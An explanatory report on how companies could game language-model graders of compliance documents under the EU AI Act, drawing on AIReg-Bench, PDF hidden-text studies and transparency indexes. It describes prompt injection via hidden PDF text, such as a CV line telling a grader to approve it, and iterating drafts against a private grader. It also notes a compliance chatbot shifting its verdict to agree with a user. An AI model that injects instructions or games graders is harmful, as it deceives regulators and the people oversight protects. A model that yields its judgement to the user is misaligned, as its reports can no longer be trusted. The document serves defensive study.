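# How audited parties can optimize their documents against language-model compliance graders

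## How a language model grades a document and how its author can influence the grade

Automated compliance grading uses a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to judge whether a document shows that a product or organisation meets a rule. Its appeal is mostly its lower cost. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that assessing one AI system under the European Union's AI Act can take up to two and a half days and cost €7,500, whereas a model can read the same paperwork in minutes. But the people who write the paperwork can find out that a model will read it and tailor it to the model.

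The *grader* is the model that reads a document and returns a score or verdict, using a *rubric*, a written list of criteria and score levels. The *audited party* is the company or person whose document is graded and who gains from a pass. A *false pass* is a favourable verdict on a document that describes a system or practice that does not comply. Marino and colleagues mention the risk that developers will try to "game" such graders through their documentation, but their experiments measure how closely models match legal experts. Most direct evidence on gaming comes from scientific peer review, courts and finance.

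### The documents

AI developers write several kinds of document that a grader might read. A model card, or system card, is a developer's published description of a model, its tests and its limits. A safety framework is a developer's published policy for identifying and managing severe risks from its models. A safety case, or assurance case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

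The EU AI Act requires the provider of a "high-risk" AI system to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market. Under *Article 11* (European Commission), the documentation must demonstrate compliance and give authorities the information they need "in a clear and comprehensive form". *Annex IV* (European Commission) lists the minimum contents, starting with the system's intended purpose, its version and the other hardware and software it interacts with. The rules apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, timeline updated October 2026).

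An assessor can also read source code or interview staff. But when Marino and colleagues interviewed six compliance experts, the experts most often named summaries of a system and its development, including model cards, as material for an assessment. Some said a single technical document can be the main object of an assessment. The result can therefore depend heavily on how one document is written.

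An invented example is a provider of credit-scoring software that banks use to decide on loan applications. Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight. In the wording that activemind.legal reproduces, the people in charge of oversight must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, override or reverse it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's recommendations. The provider's technical documentation describes a trained loan officer who reviews every refusal and can override the score with one click. The officer and the button both exist, but the screen shows the score without reasons, and the software closes each case after forty seconds, too little time to open the applicant's file. Staff cannot exercise the oversight that the provider describes, so a pass for this document would be a false pass. The provider's first draft mentions the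 forty-second limit in the paragraph on oversight.

### From file to verdict

The provider uploads a PDF, and a program called an extractor or parser converts it to plain text. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and long inputs cost more, so the operator may cut the text, split it into parts or search it for passages that seem relevant. Another program puts the remaining text into a prompt with the instructions and the rubric, sends the prompt to the model, and extracts the score from the model's reply.

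Marino and colleagues published a complete prompt of this kind. It first specifies the format of the answer, then tells the model to rate from 1 to 5 how probable it is that the excerpt depicts compliance with one article of the AI Act. The model must judge by that article alone and ignore any self-assessment in the documentation, so a bare assertion of compliance should receive no credit. After these instructions, the prompt gives an outline of the system, the text of the article and the excerpt, then a request for scores that are "rigorous but fair". The model returns a score with an explanation of 100 to 750 characters, and also rates how plausible the excerpt is as a piece of documentation. For the credit-scoring provider, the prompt would include Article 14 and the chapter on oversight, and the model might return a 4 with a paragraph of reasons.

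Operators can vary nearly every part of this grading process. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a guide to documenting the use of models as judges, lists designs in which the model compares two texts instead of scoring one, several models vote, or a person reviews the result. In one design, the program converts the probabilities that the model assigns to the answers "1" and "2" into a degree of preference, instead of reading a written score.

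One line from the operator can shift a model's grades. When Marino and colleagues asked GPT-4o for "harsh" scores on the same documents, its average excess over the median human expert fell from 0.458 to 0.125 points, although its agreement with the experts also worsened. The author's text arrives in the same prompt as the operator's, so it is reasonable to ask whether it can shift the grade too.

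A document's length can also affect its grade. Somebody has to decide which parts of a long technical file the grader receives, and if the forty-second limit is in an appendix that the pipeline drops, the grader can't weigh it. The AIReg-Bench prompt avoids this problem by taking excerpts that each address a single article. Length can also reduce the effect of editing only a small part of a document. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026), an experiment on manipulated abstracts of scientific papers, reports weaker effects on papers about twice as long, and suggests as one explanation that the abstract made up a smaller share of the text.

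No step in this pipeline examines the credit-scoring software, the bank or the loan officer. In the AIReg-Bench study, the models had only the text in the prompt, although the human experts could look things up elsewhere.

### The visible page and the text layer

Even that text may differ from what a person sees on opening the file. A PDF stores instructions for drawing shapes at positions on a page. An extractor recovers letters and words separately, using tables that link the shapes to characters and optional annotations that make search, copying and screen readers work. Liu and Ming (2026) point out in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* that the PDF standard never required the extracted text to match the displayed text. Nobody needed them to match when the format was developed, long before people gave PDFs to language models.

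They sort the resulting discrepancies into four families. The file may declare replacement text for words that look normal on the page. It may contain text that the page does not show. It may store text in a different order from the one a person would follow, so that an extractor runs down the columns of a table where a person reads across. Or its font information may be incomplete, so that different extractors fill the gaps differently. Only the second family needs *hidden text*, which a machine extracts but a person looking at the page does not notice. *PhantomLint* (2025), which describes a detector for such text, lists the common forms: letters in the colour of the background, letters too small to see, and text underneath an image or outside the visible area of the page.

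Liu and Ming state that a trustworthy pipeline would need sound and complete extraction. Let V(D) be the set of claims that a person can see in document D, and X_e(D) the set of claims in the text that extractor e produces. The extraction is *sound* if X_e(D) contains no material claim that V(D) lacks or contradicts. It is *complete* if X_e(D) includes every claim in V(D) whose absence would change the result. Extracting a hidden sentence that gives loan officers ten minutes per case would break soundness. Omitting the visible sentence about forty seconds would break completeness. Such an omission can happen by accident, and it can help or hurt an honest author.

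To test whether the discrepancies affect a model's answers, Liu and Ming built documents around 25 of them and submitted these to seven commercial AI services in March 2026, asking for summaries or answers to simple questions. They counted a service as exposed to a discrepancy if at least one of ten attempts returned the version that no person could see. Each service was exposed to between 12 and 21 of the 25. The one-in-ten threshold is lenient, but most of the exposed combinations of service and discrepancy returned the hidden version in at least eight attempts. When Liu and Ming removed only the discrepancy, none of 1,260 runs produced the planted claim. The services now have newer models, but these may not help much, because exposure depended mainly on the software that prepared the text, and the same model could receive different text through different products. Liu and Ming consider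 compliance submissions at risk, but they did not test a compliance grader.

An operator can instead turn each page into an image for the model to read, so that it sees what a person sees. But one web product in the study appeared to do this only for short PDFs and to extract text from longer ones. Text extraction usually discards the evidence that text was hidden, so a sentence in white letters looks like any other. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) note in *CrackedPDFs* that flattening a PDF can remove positions, fonts and drawing modes before any security check runs.

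### Instructions and material in one prompt

Some authors plant claims in a document, while others use *prompt injection*, which is text that the model takes as an instruction when it should judge it as part of the document. David C, a technical director at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the underlying weakness in a December 2025 blog post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In his example, a recruiter's system scores CVs against a job's requirements, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. The system follows that line as an instruction, even though the candidate supplied it as data.

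Databases once had a similar flaw, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Engineers largely fixed it by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent fix. A model receives one long sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The rubric, the article of law and the provider's chapter on oversight are all parts of that sequence. Developers can make injection harder by training the model to give priority to the operator's instructions, or by marking where the document begins and ends. David C still thinks the problem may never be eliminated, and advises against using a model where the remaining risk is intolerable.

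Hidden text and prompt injection often occur together, but either can occur alone. The strings that Liu and Ming hid made claims but gave no commands, while a command to the grader in ordinary black print would still be an injection. Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, also distinguish attacks by the content's author from attacks on the operator's instructions. An audited party could normally attempt only the first kind.

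### Four ways to a better grade

The credit-scoring provider wants a higher score on human oversight. It can improve the system by giving officers ten minutes, showing them the reasons for a credit score, and reporting the change. The rule is meant to produce this response, though it costs money and slows down lending.

A provider can lie in its document, for example by writing that officers have ten minutes when they have forty seconds. Neither a language model nor a human reader can detect the lie from the document alone, so finding it takes an inspection.

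A document can address the machine directly, with instructions to the grader or with text that only the extraction software will find. Lin (2026), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, argues that hiding self-serving instructions breaches publication ethics, whatever the author's motive and whether or not the instructions work. The same judgement seems to apply to compliance documents. Some researchers defended their hidden prompts as traps for reviewers who used AI against the rules, but a company whose regulator openly uses a grader could not make that defence. Text meant for machines is not improper in itself. For example, a chart description for screen readers is helpful if it matches the chart.

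In the remaining option, *content-preserving rewriting*, the author changes wording, emphasis or order but keeps the reported facts the same. This is the hard case because much of it is simply good writing, and Article 11 explicitly demands clarity. One legal expert in the AIReg-Bench study gave an excerpt the top mark for plausibility and remarked that its headings followed the legislation closely, which made it easier to assess. An author who arranges the oversight chapter under the headings of Article 14 helps every reader, including the grader.

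Suppose the provider moves the forty-second limit from the oversight paragraph to a table of response times near the end, and calls it a "review window" that supports prompt decisions. The file still contains every fact, but a person who knew both versions would call the second one worse because it hides the fact that decides the question. The second version may well score higher anyway. As a rough test, rewriting is legitimate when it helps a careful reader see the facts that matter, and it is gaming when it raises the score without doing so, or while making an unfavourable fact harder to find. Leaving the limit out altogether is close to lying.

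The test is hard to apply because a regulator normally sees only the final version. Even researchers who have both versions have trouble applying it. In *Review Arcade* (2026), an AI system revised scientific papers through ten rounds of AI review and was instructed not to make profound changes to the content. Scores rose for 36% of the papers, stayed the same for 42% and fell for 22%. The study does not settle whether the scores that rose did so because the papers improved or because the revisions gamed the reviewer.

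### What the author knows

How much an author can influence the grade depends on their knowledge of the rubric, their knowledge of the model and the number of tries they get. The rubric is often the easiest to obtain. The law is public, and so are the prompt and code of AIReg-Bench. Chehbouni and colleagues urge everyone who uses a model as a judge to report the final prompt so that others can reproduce and criticise the result, but this also lets audited parties read the prompt.

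The operator may name the model, or the author may guess it from the few in wide use. The author may even be able to identify the extraction software. Liu and Ming could often infer which program a service was likely using from how it misread their test files.

The number of attempts is what a regulator can most easily limit, for instance by accepting one submission a year. David C observes that attackers will probably have to refine their attempts, and that a defender who logs failures may catch them early. But the provider can build a private grader from the public rubric and a commercial model, and practise on it, paying only for the model calls. It submits a draft to this grader, reads the explanation to learn which sentence lost a point, then revises and resubmits. The regulator receives and logs only the polished version. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) uses a similar loop on scientific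 papers, changing only the presentation, and reports an average gain of 1.21 points in AI review scores.

Suppose the provider produces fifty versions of a document with identical facts, scores them with a private grader, and keeps the one that scores highest. That version scored highest partly because of its wording and partly by chance, since a model can score the same text differently on different runs. Its advantage will carry over to the regulator's run only to the extent that the regulator's model also tends to score that wording higher.

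A manipulation *transfers* if it was built against one model and also works on another. Maloyan and Namiot measured transfer rates of 50.5% to 62.6% for prompt injections on older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. On documents that nobody had tuned, agreement among the ten models in the AIReg-Bench study varied widely. Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, ranged from 0.45 to 0.92 across pairs of models. A provider that tunes its document against a poorly chosen model may find that the changes don't work on the regulator's model. A provider that knows the regulator's model and prompt can rent the same model and has little need to rely on transfer.

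## Grading technical documentation under the EU AI Act

How much a provider gains by practising on a private grader depends partly on how good the regulator's grader is. AIReg-Bench, which compares models with legal experts, is the main public test of such graders. Marino and colleagues last revised it in February 2026.

### The documents and the expert scores

Providers rarely publish the documentation that the AI Act requires, so Marino and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to write 120 excerpts about fictional systems. The systems cover eight high-risk uses: road traffic, gas supply, education, exam proctoring, hiring, dismissal, emergency dispatch and credit scoring. Each excerpt addresses one of five articles of the Act: Article 9 (risk management), Article 10 (data governance), Article 12 (record-keeping), Article 14 (human oversight) and Article 15 (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity).

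The model first invented a system, then wrote a short "compliance profile" of whether and how the system breaches the article, and finally wrote an excerpt of documentation to fit the profile. A third of the excerpts were meant to lean towards compliance. The others contained a violation, which had to be subtle and realistic.

One excerpt describes software that predicts road hazards. Its training data came mostly from affluent central districts. Outlying areas had about 35% of the road network but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports, and the software rated incidents there as 17% less risky on average. The excerpt discloses all this, along with some partial remedies and a warning to users. Three experts scored the excerpt 2, 3 and 3 for compliance with Article 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored it 3, because the provider had documented the gaps thoroughly but had not closed them.

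Six people, all law students, law graduates or qualified lawyers, scored the excerpts. Each excerpt received scores from three of them, who each spent about twenty minutes on it. They used the same 1-to-5 scale as the models, and the median of the three scores served as the reference.

The experts often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement among raters where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.651. Marino and colleagues call this moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two annotators, one who tended to score about 0.9 points low and another who tended to score 0.6 points high. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786. The widest split was over a credit-scoring system under Article 9, which received scores of 1, 5 and 5, leaving no clear right answer for a grader to match.

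### What agreement measures

To compare each model with the expert medians, Marino and colleagues used Cohen's kappa with quadratic weights. The calculation squares the difference between the two scores for each document, so a miss by one point counts 1, a miss by two counts 4 and a miss by four counts 16. It then compares the average of these squares, D_observed, with D_expected, the average that would result from pairing the model's scores with the experts' scores at random:

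κ_w = 1 − D_observed / D_expected

The ten models' scores ranged from 0.624 (o3 mini) to 0.863 (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Gemini therefore had about 14% of the squared error that random pairing would produce, and o3 mini had about 38%. Gemini matched the median exactly on 60% of the 120 excerpts and missed it by more than one point on 7.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Average difference from expert median | Scored above median | Scored below median |
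|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | −0.225 | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | −0.067 | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | +0.242 | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | +0.458 | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | −0.150 | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | +0.492 | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | −0.108 | 22.5% | 35.8% |
| o3 | 0.723 | −0.192 | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | +0.258 | 39.2% | 20.8% |
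| o3 mini | 0.624 | +0.742 | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Gemini's 0.863 is not comparable with the experts' 0.651, because taking the median of three scores cancels out some of each expert's quirks. A fairer test is whether a model comes closer to the remaining experts than the expert it would replace does. On the 60 excerpts in this test, Gemini 2.5 Pro could replace any of the three experts, and GPT-5 and Grok 4 could each replace two. The other seven models could not replace any.

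Kappa also depends on how widely the scores spread. The benchmark deliberately mixes good and bad systems, and of the experts' 360 scores, 111 were 5s and 56 were 1s. Pairing such scores at random produces large disagreements, which makes a given error look small by comparison. Because real providers all want to pass, their documents would probably look more alike, and the same average error would give a lower kappa. The benchmark figures may therefore overstate how well a model would sort real submissions.

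Agreement between two models is even weaker evidence of accuracy. GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini agreed with each other at 0.92, more closely than either agreed with the experts, and both gave scores that were almost half a point too high on average. A regulator who checked one model against the other would see close agreement and miss that both were too lenient. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in regulated customer service, reports 92.22% agreement between configurations of its model judge and describes the figure as a measure of consistency rather than accuracy.

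### Lenient graders

On average, five of the ten models scored above the expert median and five scored below it, so leniency depends on the model. The most lenient was o3 mini, which scored above the median on 54.2% of the excerpts and below it on only 1.7%, although the prompt asked for rigorous scores.

Even so, o3 mini put the documents in roughly the right order. The rank correlation between its scores and the experts' was 0.798, where 1 means the same order, and the best model reached only 0.856. o3 mini's main fault was scoring too high. This matters to an audited party because a regulator who uses a grader has to set a pass mark. If the mark is 4, a grader that adds 0.74 points on average brings a document that deserves a 3 close to passing.

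Marino and colleagues also measured how well each grader separates passes from fails, which kappa doesn't capture. They treated scores of 4 and 5 as compliant and 1 to 3 as non-compliant, then computed an F1 score, which is high when a grader passes most compliant documents and few others. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest F1 score, 0.913, although it ranked seventh on kappa. o3 mini had the lowest, 0.736.

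An operator can ask a lenient model to be stricter, as researchers have also tried in AI peer review. Asking GPT-4o for "harsh" scores removed most of its leniency, but its kappa fell from 0.775 to 0.722 and its rank correlation with the experts fell from 0.842 to 0.791. Lowering every score by the same amount would have left the order almost unchanged, so the harsh prompt must also have moved some documents down the ranking in ways that didn't match the experts' judgments. An operator who knows how much a model overscores on average could instead raise the pass mark without changing the order.

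### No author was trying to win

Marino and colleagues built the benchmark's documents in a way that keeps out most gaming. GPT-4.1 mini wrote each excerpt to match a profile and was not rewarded for high scores. Its instructions were to report the facts soberly and not to claim compliance. The road-hazard excerpt therefore states in its first paragraph that low-income and suburban neighbourhoods are underrepresented. A provider that wanted to pass would probably not say so this plainly or this early.

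The instructions also ruled out violations that consist of "lies or missing details" in the documentation, because the benchmark is about flaws in the system itself. It therefore doesn't cover lying and omission, two of the easiest ways to get a false pass. It also doesn't include two versions of the same document that state the same facts in different words, so it can't be used to measure how much wording alone changes a score.

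Real assessments also involve more conversation. The compliance experts Marino and colleagues interviewed described long exchanges between lawyers, technical staff and regulators. An assessor could ask the credit-scoring provider how long a loan officer has to look at each file, but a grader that reads one excerpt and returns one score has no step for follow-up questions.

### Newer models and existing tools

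All ten models are now at least a year old, and no one seems to have published a rerun of AIReg-Bench on models from 2026. Newer models do know the Act well. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) asked several systems 110 open-ended questions about the Act and checked the answers against expert-written criteria. GPT-5.5 met 92% to 95% of the criteria when given either a web search tool or excerpts retrieved from supplied documents. It did nearly as well when a simulated user objected that its answer might contain hallucinations. But explaining what Article 14 requires is a different task from deciding whether forty seconds per case satisfies it.

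In the challenge, GPT-5.4 marked the answers by making a separate pass-or-fail decision on each criterion, and a human reviewer agreed with all 50 of the decisions they checked. Narrow criteria seem to make agreement easier than a single score from 1 to 5 for a whole excerpt, but they can also make the result depend on a phrase. Two questions required a clear "no", and answers failed that criterion in 45 of 48 judgements on one question and 43 of 48 on the other, typically for saying "not necessarily". Virgolin and colleagues concede that this may partly reflect the annotator's preference. An author who had seen the criterion could have met it by replacing "not necessarily" with "no".

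Most publicly available compliance tools do not read documentation, though researchers have built separate graders for model cards and assurance cases. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 AI Act checkers. Eight were questionnaires, which depend entirely on what the provider says about itself, and only three accepted documents. Only four or five of the tools covered each of Articles 9 to 15, which contain the main requirements for high-risk systems.

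One of the chatbot checkers wrongly classified a system as prohibited, then corrected its answer to high-risk when the user objected. Tao and colleagues still treat the reversal as a sign that the chatbot tends to agree with its user. A provider might also object to a correct answer, and the chatbot might change that too.

### Taking the rule away

A model can agree with experts without applying the legal text in its prompt. When Marino and colleagues removed the article's text from the prompt and left only its number, GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.775 to 0.654, still higher than o3 mini's kappa with the text. This result alone proves little, because GPT-4o may have learned the Act in training.

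Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested the point more directly in *Verdict Without the Rule*. They gave five open models a rule and a case description, and asked for a one-word answer, compliant or non-compliant. Then they kept the case fixed and either deleted the rule, replaced it with one from an unrelated field, or negated it by turning "must" into "must not". The 3,946 cases came from 20 domains, including the AI Act, European and American privacy law, financial regulation and the policies of companies such as Google and Reddit.

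Averaged over the three alterations, only 1.3% to 9.4% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. The lowest rate was for Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that the team adapted to a task outside its training. It returned "compliant" almost every time and was right in 51% of cases, so its low rate is little evidence that it can resist the alterations. The four general-purpose models were right in 90% to 92% of cases, and 7.0% to 9.4% of their verdicts changed.

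The three alterations differ in how well they show whether a model follows the supplied rule. A lawyer who knows privacy law would often reach the same verdict without the rule's text, so a verdict that stays the same after deletion may be sound. An unchanged verdict is harder to justify after negation, because a reader who follows the supplied rule should often reverse the verdict when an obligation becomes a prohibition. Yet negation changed only 6% to 14% of the general-purpose models' verdicts.

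Sadhu and colleagues caution that many of the cases were easy. With the rule deleted, the general-purpose models were still right in 87.5% to 91.6% of cases, so the descriptions alone must have revealed most of the answers. To test cases where the rule matters, the team ran a rule-necessity control, limited to those that each model judged correctly with the rule and wrongly without it. The general-purpose models had between 94 and 187 such cases each, at most 5% of the total. Among these, swapping the rule changed 73% to 78% of the verdicts, compared with 8% to 12% across all cases.

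They conclude that models follow the rule closely when the outcome depends on it. The jump is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because they had selected cases where the verdict changed when the right rule was removed, and a swap also removes the right rule. When they re-paired the verdicts at random within each group, 67% to 72% changed anyway, and only Llama 3.1 8B clearly exceeded its own random figure. Negation changed 33% to 52% of the verdicts in these cases, but each group had only 31 to 53 cases.

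The results also depend on the set-up. The standard prompt cut each rule off after 300 characters, so it may sometimes have omitted the decisive clause. Changing the rule altered 31.8% of Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts on contract excerpts, where the rule and the text are more closely matched, compared with 8.1% on the main set.

The one-word answers may matter most. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, an earlier paper by Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), presents sets of two rules and two cases in which neither the rule nor the case reveals the answer on its own. In one set, the first rule lets a bank apply lighter checks to dormant retail accounts below $1,000 and to institutional accounts below $5,000, and the second rule swaps the limits. The cases are a retail account and an institutional account, each holding $2,500. To get all four combinations right, a model has to find the limit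 for the account's type and compare it with the balance.

Llama 3.1 8B did no better than chance when it had to answer at once. When allowed to reason step by step, it got all four combinations right in 74.4% of a sample of 40 sets. The sample is small, but the result suggests that graders depend much more on the rule when they reason before answering. Asking for the relevant clause may not be enough. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, telling models to copy out the clause before giving a verdict did not significantly improve any of them. The instruction made Qwen2.5 7B slightly worse on cases where Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model in the study, had given the same verdict however the rule was changed.

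### What the author controls

If changing the rule barely affects a verdict, the description of the case must determine most of it. In a compliance assessment, the audited party writes that description, so it can influence the grade. This is an inference, because Sadhu and colleagues altered only the rules and say they did not test changes to the case text.

How much the author can influence the verdict depends on what in the text the model responds to. A good grader should respond to the facts in a document, so that the author can change the verdict only by improving the system, lying or leaving something out. If the model responds to tone and vocabulary, the author can get a better verdict by rewording the document without changing its content. A model that is insensitive to the rule could be responding to either the facts or the wording.

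Some evidence suggests that vocabulary alone can distinguish compliant from non-compliant excerpts. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu and colleagues trained a simple word-counting model on the AIReg-Bench excerpts without giving it the text of the law. Given one compliant and one non-compliant excerpt, the model ranked them correctly about 96% of the time. They attribute this to the "stylistic register" of the excerpts, which GPT-4.1 mini wrote after it had received the compliance outcome.

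That explanation is plausible but hard to confirm from word counts, because documents about systems with a stop button will also use different words from documents about systems without one. The word counter also learned from the benchmark's own labels, and nobody has shown that GPT-5 or Gemini relies on the same cues. Still, the result weakens the case for trusting a high kappa on this benchmark, because a grader could get one without applying the Act.

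Even with better reasoning about the rule, a provider's wording would still influence the grade, because the Act itself makes some of that wording decisive. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) notes that Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider writes in its instructions, promotional material and technical documentation. Article 10's requirements for training data depend on that purpose. The road-hazard excerpt confines the software to metropolitan core areas, which makes the missing suburban data look less serious. Gemini's response flagged this restriction and questioned whether it was enough. A better-drafted purpose might have drawn less criticism.

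A direct test would compare four versions of the credit-scoring provider's chapter on oversight, giving the human reviewer either forty seconds or ten minutes per case, in either plain or polished language. A grader that applies Article 14 should score the ten-minute versions higher and ignore the polish. Any difference in score between the plain and polished versions with the same time limit would measure how much the provider can gain from wording alone.

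## Automated scoring of model cards, transparency reports and assurance cases

A grader that applies Article 14 has to decide whether the facts in a document amount to compliance. Some automated graders of AI documentation have the easier task of checking only whether a developer has disclosed certain facts. The agent built for the Foundation Model Transparency Index works this way, and so does the AI Transparency Atlas. Researchers have also used language models to review assurance cases, which requires judging whether an argument holds. No public reports describe anyone gaming these systems, so the weaknesses described below are inferences from their published rubrics, prompts and results.

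### The Transparency Index agent

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run from Stanford University, rates AI companies each year on how much they disclose about their main models. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the size of the training data to protection for whistleblowers. Each indicator is worth one point or nothing, and comes with a definition, notes on what earns the point, and an invented example of a good answer.

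Seven companies wrote their own reports for the Index. For the other six (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI), the team searched public sources by hand and also ran an agent, a program in which a model, here Anthropic's Claude 4, can use tools over several steps. For each indicator, the agent could run up to ten web searches, restricted to sites the company controls, and extract the text of any PDFs it found. Its prompt contained the indicator's definition, notes and example answer. It had to return a 1 if the company clearly satisfied all the criteria and a 0 otherwise, along with its confidence, the evidence with web addresses, a list of what was missing, and a justification.

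Wan and colleagues compared the information that the agent and the people found, not their scores. For the average company, the agent missed something on 8 indicators and found something extra on 13. Most of the extra information was about usage policies and other topics that companies spread across many web pages. The agent did worse on training data and computing power, where it found more than the people on only one indicator for every two companies. The team says this is because these indicators require close reading of a few long documents.

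The agent also returned passages that looked relevant but weren't, and it often took an expert to tell. The team therefore used it only to gather information. People checked everything it found, and no AI system proposed or decided a published score. Two team members scored each indicator separately and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions.

The irrelevant passages reveal an obvious weakness that an author could exploit. A paragraph could use an indicator's vocabulary and resemble the example answer but leave out a required detail. An expert would probably notice the omission, but a pipeline that published the agent's own scores might award the point. The agent would also have trouble catching a false statement, because it read only the company's sites. This restriction excludes inaccurate press reports, but also accurate ones that contradict the company.

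### Points for disclosure

In 2025 the team gave companies the example answers for the first time. IBM, which rose from 64 points to 95, copied their formatting in almost every disclosure. It also disclosed a great deal, including a cost of about $10 million for its model, and earned six points that no other company did, so formatting doesn't explain its score. The team had also asked for self-contained answers. Still, IBM's report shows how closely a company may follow a published template when its score depends on it. The agent's prompt contained the same examples, so the model would easily match an answer in that format to them. Nobody has tested whether it would accept an answer that has the format but little content.

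Whether a company earns a point sometimes depends on the form of its answer. The *Meta Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) gives Meta no point for the energy used to train Llama 4, because Meta stated power in watts instead of total energy. The same disclosure lists 7.38 million hours of chip time at 700 watts per chip, or roughly 5,200 megawatt-hours. Meta might have earned the point by adding that calculation and a note on the method, without revealing anything new. This would be legitimate rewriting, because it would also help a careful human reader.

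A company can earn other points by stating that it does not or cannot do something. One indicator requires disclosure of the rules under which outside researchers can get free credits to use a model. A developer also earns the point by disclosing that it gives no credits, and Meta earned it this way, since anyone can download its model. A developer that cannot estimate its energy use can earn the point for energy use by explaining what information it lacks and why.

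These rules make sense in an index of transparency, but under them a high score is not evidence of good practice. If the credit-scoring provider from the earlier example stated its forty-second limit, a grader of disclosure would raise its score, while a grader of substance should lower it. Scoring substance, as the human graders at the non-profit SaferAI do with safety frameworks, requires judging whether the disclosed practice is good enough. A regulator that used a transparency score in place of that judgement would wrongly pass some documents even if every author were honest.

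The Index also gives some idea of how much feedback can help an author. The team sent each company its initial scores and gave it a week to respond, though many exchanges lasted longer. Companies clarified, corrected or updated their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by 9.71 points, with AI21 Labs gaining 19. Some of these changes added new information and others corrected the team's mistakes, so the increase is not a measure of gaming. Companies also had to persuade people who could ask questions, unlike an author who practises on a private grader.

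### The AI Transparency Atlas

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) uses language models to score documents against a rubric built from Annex IV of the AI Act and the Stanford index. The rubric has eight sections. The paper gives the number of subsections as 23, but its table lists 36. Safety evaluation (25%), critical risk (20%) and model data (15%) together carry 60% of the weight. Critical risk covers dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

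For each subsection, the pipeline generates search queries, collects results through the search company Perplexity and passes them to three language models. Each model labels the documentation "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the pipeline uses the majority label. Grading 50 AI models cost less than $3 in total.

It is unclear how many points a "mentioned" rating earns. Mamirov and colleagues write that superficial statements score lower than thorough ones, but the project's website, AI Transparency Atlas, describes an all-or-nothing rule, in which a subsection earns full points if the information is present and none otherwise. The published totals fit the website's rule. Across the 50 models, documentation lost 148 points for deception, 124 for hallucinations and 116 for child safety, all multiples of the 4 points each subsection is worth. Under that rule, 37 of the 50 models got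 no points for deception. If a passing mention counts as present, one vague sentence would earn as many points as a full evaluation.

Because the weights are public, an author can work out which additions would raise a document's score most. This example uses the website's figures for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max in April 2026. The last column assumes that Alibaba adds enough text to get full marks for critical risk and safety evaluation, and changes nothing else.

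| Section | Weight | Qwen3-Max's result | Points | Points after the additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model details | 15 | 93.3% | 14 | 14 |
| Inputs and outputs | 6 | 100% | 6 | 6 |
| Model data | 15 | 86.7% | 13 | 13 |
| Implementation and sustainability | 5 | 40% | 2 | 2 |
| Intended use | 10 | 70% | 7 | 7 |
| Critical risk | 20 | 55% | 11 | 20 |
| Safety evaluation | 25 | 16% | 4 | 25 |
| Risk mitigations | 4 | 100% | 4 | 4 |
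| Total | 100 | | 61 | 91 |

The additions would raise Qwen3-Max's score by 30 points with no change to the model. They would also put it ahead of GPT-5, which has the same results in the other six sections and totals 87.

Such a rise would be legitimate if Alibaba ran the tests and published the results, because the Atlas would then have served its purpose. But the results do not affect the score. A developer whose model failed every jailbreak test (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) would get the same 4 points as one whose model passed them all. A developer that ran no tests might also get the points by writing a paragraph that sounds specific enough.

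An author can also raise the score with less work. Passages on deception, hallucinations and child safety, the three topics on which the 50 models lost the most points, are worth 12 points together. Results from red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and figures on energy use are worth 1 point each, so an author with little time would leave them for last.

Headings may also affect a card's score. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in 100 model cards from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and usage information alone appeared under 97 of them. They conclude that this variety makes it nearly impossible to extract and compare information systematically. The Atlas's searches would probably find a card's information more easily if the card used the Atlas's own subsection names. Using those names would help honest authors, but it would also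 help someone who wrote almost nothing under them.

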